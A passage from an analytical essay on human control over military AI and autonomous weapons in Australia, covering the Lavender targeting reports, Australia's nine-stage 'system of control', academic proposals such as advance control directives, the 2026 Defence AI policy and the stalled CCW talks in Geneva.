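These tools are a hard case for Byrne because a person formally approves the targets. Lavender does not fire anything, so it is not an autonomous weapon by Byrne's definition.

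A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes the dispute over how meaningful officers' approval of AI recommendations was. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army relied heavily on AI-derived lists and spent very little time checking them. Officers reportedly approved Lavender's recommendations after about twenty seconds. The Israeli military replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that such systems aid human analysis rather than replace it, and that the reported figures were baseless.

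The disputed figures include a list of 37,000 people. At twenty seconds each, one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If approvals were made in roughly this way, a person made every decision but hardly ever understood enough about the case to exercise meaningful control. If analysts checked each case properly, as the Israeli account says, the tools might meet Byrne's standard.

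Byrne's concept of control can apply to these tools, but the treaty Byrne supports probably cannot, because it covers weapons that use sensors to detect and engage targets. Limits on area and duration would not help either, since the tools name particular people. Byrne reported in 2024 that the Palestinian delegation at a conference in Vienna had accused supporters of regulation of preferring theory to the real example of Gaza. The gap in the treaty lends some support to that complaint.

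A rule for such tools would have to address the quality of the approval. The Australian Human Rights Commission asked for an "informed human in the loop" who actively scrutinises the results, according to Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The article on The Cove makes a more practical proposal, that a legal officer ask before each strike whether the army can show the target is lawful without relying on the AI. An officer with twenty seconds usually could not answer that question.

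### Speed and the safety of soldiers

Armed forces have two main arguments for more autonomy, and the one about soldiers' safety is easier to answer. Defence told the parliamentary inquiry that autonomous weapons could save lives and reduce the risk to its personnel. Skyborne Technologies advertises an armed version of the Cerberus as a way to remove soldiers from the front line. Byrne doesn't really discuss this benefit in her three articles, but she doesn't need to deny it, because a soldier who steers the Warfighter from 5.5 kilometres away is already much safer, and a person still decides when it fires.

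The argument from speed is more of a problem because waiting for a person takes time. In its AI policy, Defence expects faster decisions to give Australia an advantage, and the article on The Cove describes a hypothetical commander with ninety seconds to approve a strike. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* warns of operational pressure to take humans out of the loop for speed.

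Byrne replies that speed is itself a danger. According to the 2023 article, the pace and scale of these weapons, or a machine error, could accelerate and intensify a conflict. In 2026 Byrne wrote that military uses of AI such as Israel's "accelerate the speed and scale of killing". The argument is most convincing where both sides use autonomous weapons, because one mistaken attack could trigger retaliation before anyone checked what had happened.

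The argument is less convincing as advice to a single army, since slowing down Australia's forces would not make an enemy slow down too. Byrne's answer has to be a treaty that binds both sides, and it would help only if Australia's likely opponents joined and complied.

The need for speed also varies a lot. A ship under missile attack may have only seconds, but its defences fire at nearby objects for a short time, so the treaty Byrne now supports could allow them. An army working through a list of names could usually take longer than twenty seconds over each one, though it would then attack fewer people.

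Jamming is a better argument for autonomy than speed, because it can make remote control impossible. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* describes Ukrainian pilots flying drones by remote control towards bombers on Russian airbases. If a drone lost its signal, software trained on pictures of those bombers took over and completed the attack. People had already chosen the airbases, the time and the type of aircraft, so the software had little left to decide. It would have far more to decide if it were trained to recognise people and an army used it over a town for six hours.

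## Australia's "system of control" and Byrne's response

The Australian government answers critics like Byrne by pointing out that people already control its weapons at many stages, from the decision to acquire one to the review after an attack. It calls this a "system of control" and concludes that existing law is enough. Byrne's main objection is that the system does not specify what a person must decide when a weapon attacks.

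### The 2019 paper and its nine stages

Australia had taken most of this position by late 2018. In its statement *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva called a ban premature and argued that a weapon nobody controls has no military use. The second point is partly right, because commanders don't want weapons that may attack their own troops. But armies found landmines useful for decades even though they could not control who stepped on them.

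The fuller account came in a March 2019 working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts, which Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists as *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Devitt and Copeland (2022) name the system's nine stages in *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*.

The system begins with law and government policy. Engineers then design and develop the weapon, and others test, evaluate and review it. In the fourth stage, the military accepts the weapon into service and trains and certifies its users. Three more stages come before deployment: selecting the weapon, setting the parameters for its use, and another round of certification and training. The eighth stage covers strategic and military controls on the use of force, such as rules of engagement, which govern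 when troops may fire. The ninth is an evaluation after the attack, and its lessons feed back into the earlier stages.

Australia concluded that if states meet their existing legal obligations, there is "no need to implement a specific ban" for now. The paper therefore argued against a ban as well as describing military practice. In a 2020 concept document quoted by Devitt and Copeland, the Australian Defence Force describes the paper and an earlier one on weapons reviews as an attempt to show that existing law can regulate both current weapons and those now expected.

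Russia made a similar case at the same session. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS*, Russia argued in its paper that the existing rules need no updating and that the person who plans an operation decides whether and how to use such weapons. In 2015, however, an Australian Senate committee was not convinced that existing law alone should govern autonomous weapons and recommended that the country support international efforts to regulate them, as Devitt and Copeland also recount.

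### From a rifle to an autonomous strike

Lauren Sanders gives the clearest explanation of the idea in an April 2024 post, *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI*. Sanders is a legal researcher at the University of Queensland who served in the Australian Army for several decades as a signals and legal officer.

Sanders starts with the example of a soldier firing a rifle to show that many people exercise some control over a single shot. Before the soldier fires, the government has decided to buy that rifle, and testers have confirmed that it works as expected and meets legal standards. The soldier has learned how to use it and what its limits are, and orders restrict when and how the soldier may fire.

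The same reasoning can cover an autonomous weapon. Sanders argues that if designers and commanders set suitable limits, the weapon could carry out lethal strikes without human action after the decision to deploy it and still comply fully with the law of armed conflict. Proportionality makes this difficult, because the military value of a strike changes with the time, the place and the wider situation. Sanders proposes a control, set during programming or deployment, that would stop the weapon from making strikes whose proportionality it could not adequately assess.

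This legal argument is coherent, and the absence of a person at the moment of the strike is not enough to answer it, because a cruise missile may also arrive long after anyone last gave it a command. But somebody chose the missile's target. The soldier in the rifle example is also a control that the autonomous strike lacks, because a soldier may notice that the person in the doorway has dropped the gun. Without the soldier, the earlier controls must also account for such changes, so their quality matters much more.

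Some defenders of autonomous weapons treat programming and advance authorisation as forms of human control in themselves. Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, offers the most developed version of this view in *Meaningful Human Command*. Devitt notes that people cannot speed up careful reasoning. Some weapons act faster than anyone can think, and others run for so long with so little happening that nobody could stay alert. Devitt therefore proposes that people do the thinking beforehand.

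The "advance control directive" is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. A commander would first work with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials. Developers would slow down a fast system, or speed up a slow one, until a person could follow its decisions. The commander could then sign a directive authorising the weapon to act within stated limits, and investigators could check any incident against it.

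This is a better reply to Byrne than the chain of command, since someone does think about what the weapon will attack. But the medical comparison is weaker than it looks. A doctor at the bedside can see when the situation is not the one the patient had in mind when writing the directive, whereas an autonomous weapon may have nobody there to notice. Patients also make these choices about their own bodies, while the people in a weapon's path have not consented to the risk.

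Devitt leaves open whether such weapons can be predictable enough, and the proposal specifies no operational limits. A directive could order an attack on army trucks on one road for ten minutes, but it could also order an attack on anyone who looks like a fighter, across a whole province, for a month. Byrne could probably accept something like the first order for some weapons, but certainly not the second.

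The law scholar Rob McLaughlin defends the existing law on different grounds. In the conference slides *Some Legal Aspects of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, McLaughlin (2021) argued that the key legal issue is whether a weapon can tell civilians from combatants, rather than whether it is under meaningful human control, but allowed that the ethical issue might be different. Telling them apart looks easier at sea, where there are fewer civilians and a weapon could compare what it detects with a database of known ships. McLaughlin therefore suggested considering prohibitions for particular settings instead of an early general ban, which might also rule out weapons that distinguish civilians from combatants better than current ones do.

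That suggestion is closer to Byrne's current position than McLaughlin's rejection of a general ban implies, because limits on area also depend on the setting. McLaughlin also found a problem in existing law. The law of the sea defines a warship as having a commanding officer and a crew under military discipline. If an uncrewed vessel counts only as an auxiliary, it may defend itself but has no right to attack. McLaughlin thought the existing legal scheme was adequate for now, but this example suggests that states may have to settle some basic questions before relying on it.

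### Byrne's objections from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Caldwell and Byrne noted that the government considered a ban premature although it acknowledged considerable risks. They complained that Defence discussed human control in connection with weapons reviews but avoided the subject when it came to targeting. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a legal review of every new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Targeting concerns a particular attack. For example, a weapon might pass its review for use against warships in open water, but someone would still have to decide whether to release it near a fishing fleet.

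In 2019 General Angus Campbell, then Chief of the Defence Force, said that there was no one answer to the question of where the human sits. The operator of a ship's missile defences does have a different job from the pilot of an armed drone, and a rule that gave both the same role would make little sense. But these differences don't rule out a minimum level of human control for both.

In 2021 Byrne welcomed the idea of a domestic "system of governance", provided that international rules inform it. In the February 2026 article, Byrne gave a practical reason for wanting common rules. Australia develops military technology with Britain and the United States under the AUKUS security agreement, and the three countries may interpret the law of armed conflict differently. A treaty would give them the same requirements.

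Byrne criticised Australia's position more sharply in a July 2023 article for the Australian Institute of International Affairs. By then Australia was willing to endorse measures on the design, development and use of autonomous weapons, but insisted that they must not reflect a legal requirement. Byrne wrote that, even when asked directly, the government had not confirmed that it would ensure human control over the weapons' critical functions, or said what such control would require. Byrne thought Defence's appeal to the chain of command did not address the issue.

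Byrne also dismissed Defence's work on AI ethics because its frameworks were not government policy and it "completely overlooked" the main ethical concerns. Byrne was right that the frameworks were not policy. Defence's science organisation had published a method for ethical AI after a 2019 workshop with 104 people from 45 organisations, but Devitt and Copeland explain that it did not represent the government's views.

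The second complaint was too strong. The method includes questions about how people control an AI system, and it requires a commander to sufficiently understand how a system behaves before using it. It also includes a warning about "moral crumple zones", in which the human operator takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. That warning supports Byrne's view of the chain of command, since an officer can be formally accountable for something they had little power to prevent. But Byrne's deeper concern was whether a machine should decide to kill at all, and a better procedure for managing risk does not settle that.

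In the February 2026 article, Byrne wrote that the system of control does not address requirements for human control in the design and use of weapons. Byrne added that the government had still not formally adopted the ethics checklist or acknowledged that fully autonomous weapons that target humans are morally and legally unacceptable.

### Points of control without a standard

Taken literally, Byrne's criticism of the system overstates the case, because two of the nine stages cover design and the parameters for using a weapon. Existing law also sets some requirements at these stages. Devitt and Copeland point out that before users deploy a weapon, they must understand its functions and limitations and be reasonably confident about how it will operate. That comes close to the predictability that Stop Killer Robots asks for.

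But the framework, as Sanders describes it, lists places where people could exercise control without setting how much control they must exercise. A rule at the sixth stage, for example, might forbid launching an autonomous weapon over an inhabited area or require a person to approve every human target. Under the framework, the government could adopt such limits or much looser ones.

Sanders, who broadly supports the framework, agrees that the standards are missing and writes that Australia must now "fill in those blanks". People from government, universities and the defence industry largely agreed at a conference at the University of Queensland. They wanted the system to specify what standards a machine must meet, how the checks fit together, and which legal judgments people may not delegate to a machine.

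This is harder for autonomous weapons than for a rifle. Testers can measure how often a rifle's bullets hit a target at a given distance, and a lawyer can judge the result fairly easily. For an autonomous weapon, they would also have to decide how reliably its software must recognise the right kind of object, and whether it can call off a strike when something else appears within the area the explosion would damage. Someone has to choose an acceptable failure rate for each of these. Sanders regards that choice as largely a policy decision about legal risk, and one that governments have hardly explored.

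According to Sanders, the framework's main strengths can also be weaknesses. It mostly describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so it is easy to adopt and the people who must apply it will understand it. For the same reason, a military could adopt it without changing anything.

Spreading the checks over a weapon's whole life also lets lawyers and engineers catch problems long before an attack, but each may assume that legal compliance is someone else's job. Assaad, Dorsey and Renic raise this worry in *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, their introduction to a special issue of the Australian Army Journal, which the Army's own research centre publishes. They ask, among other things, how to maintain legal responsibility when decision-making becomes complex and distributed.

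Many checks help only if they do not all fail in the same way. Suppose that each of the eight stages before the after-action evaluation catches half of the dangerous faults that reach it. If the stages work independently, only one fault in 256 gets through. But if they all rely on the same test data, and those data include no farmers who carry rifles, a weapon that mistakes such farmers for fighters could pass all eight. The after-action evaluation might well reveal the mistake, but only after someone had died.

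A human decision at the time of the attack would be valuable partly because it draws on different information, namely what is happening at the target. It would add much less if the person saw only the weapon's output and had a few seconds to approve the attack. So Byrne's demand that a person choose the target also needs a standard, and the same kind of testing could show whether the person's review catches any errors.

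### Wong's statement and the 2026 policy

In September 2025, Foreign Minister Penny Wong told the UN Security Council that "decisions of life and death must never be delegated to machines". Byrne quoted this at the start of the February 2026 article and wrote that Australia's conduct in the 2026 talks would show whether its position matched Wong's words.

Wong's statement sounds like Byrne's view, but the government could reconcile it with the system of control by treating the life-and-death decision as the decision to deploy a weapon, which a person makes even when software later picks the target. If the decision is instead whether to attack a particular person, the strike that Sanders considers potentially lawful would break Wong's rule. Wong does not specify which decision is meant, and much of the dispute between Byrne and the government depends on this distinction.

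Byrne also wrote in February that it was not yet clear whether Australian policy would enshrine this red line. Defence released its policy on the responsible use of AI the following month, and Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) covered it on 19 March. The policy does not contain Wong's rule or an equivalent. It describes human judgment and accountability as central to the lawful use of AI, but is much more specific about accountability than about judgment.

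Under the policy, the Australian Department of Defence must always have an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, who answers for what an AI system does. When a system moves from acquisition into service, a different officer may take over, and Defence must document the transfer. The outgoing officer must record the system's risks, limitations and controls and explain them to the successor. Other officials remain accountable for their own contributions.

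This partly solves Sanders's problem of diffuse responsibility, because at each stage a particular official would find it hard to claim that compliance was someone else's job. It also gives Defence a policy, which Byrne had rightly said was missing in 2023. But the policy's examples of Accountable Officers are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who may be far removed from the person who launches the weapon.

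The Accountable Officer also chooses the control model, and the policy's examples go as far as "Machine-Machine-Teaming". Many officers would probably choose a strict model, but an officer could choose a loose one and still comply with the policy if no objection arose in the legal review.

Defence still gives much the same answer that Byrne criticised in 2023. *From hardware to algorithms* (Veñegas, 2026) presents an August interview in which Defence's chief data officer and an AI strategist explain how autonomy changes decision-making while commanders stay accountable for outcomes.

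### Australia and the talks in Geneva

Australia's record in the UN talks is mixed. In November 2025 it was one of 156 countries to vote for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee. The resolution supported the CCW's work on drafting elements of an instrument, with a view to negotiations. But Australia also joined a group of states in insisting that any negotiations take place within the CCW and that nobody prejudge their outcome.

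That same month, 44 countries told a CCW meeting in a paper that they were ready to move towards negotiations based on the expert group's draft text. Australia did not endorse the paper. Byrne wrote that Australia's claim to support progress therefore "appears empty".

That may be a little harsh, since a government can support drafting a text before it commits to negotiating a treaty. But by insisting on negotiating only in the CCW, Australia predictably gives a few states a veto over the treaty, whatever its own intentions are. In its 2025 primer, SafeGround acknowledged that the expert group had made some progress towards a common understanding of human control, but it accused a handful of states of abusing the consensus rule to obstruct agreement.

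*Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that at the Review Conference of November 2026, the convention's 128 parties agreed to hold more talks but could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which left open whether any future measures would be binding. This outcome is compatible with Australia's request a year earlier that talks stay in the CCW and that nobody prejudge the result.

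Australia can set a standard for its own forces despite the deadlock, because it does not need Russia's consent to do so. In the 2023 article, Byrne called for clearer domestic policy as well as new international law, and quoted the Labor MP Maria Vamvakinou, who wanted a national policy that "strictly regulates and defines human control". Labor, which has governed since 2022, could specify in the Defence policy which decisions a person must make before a weapon attacks.
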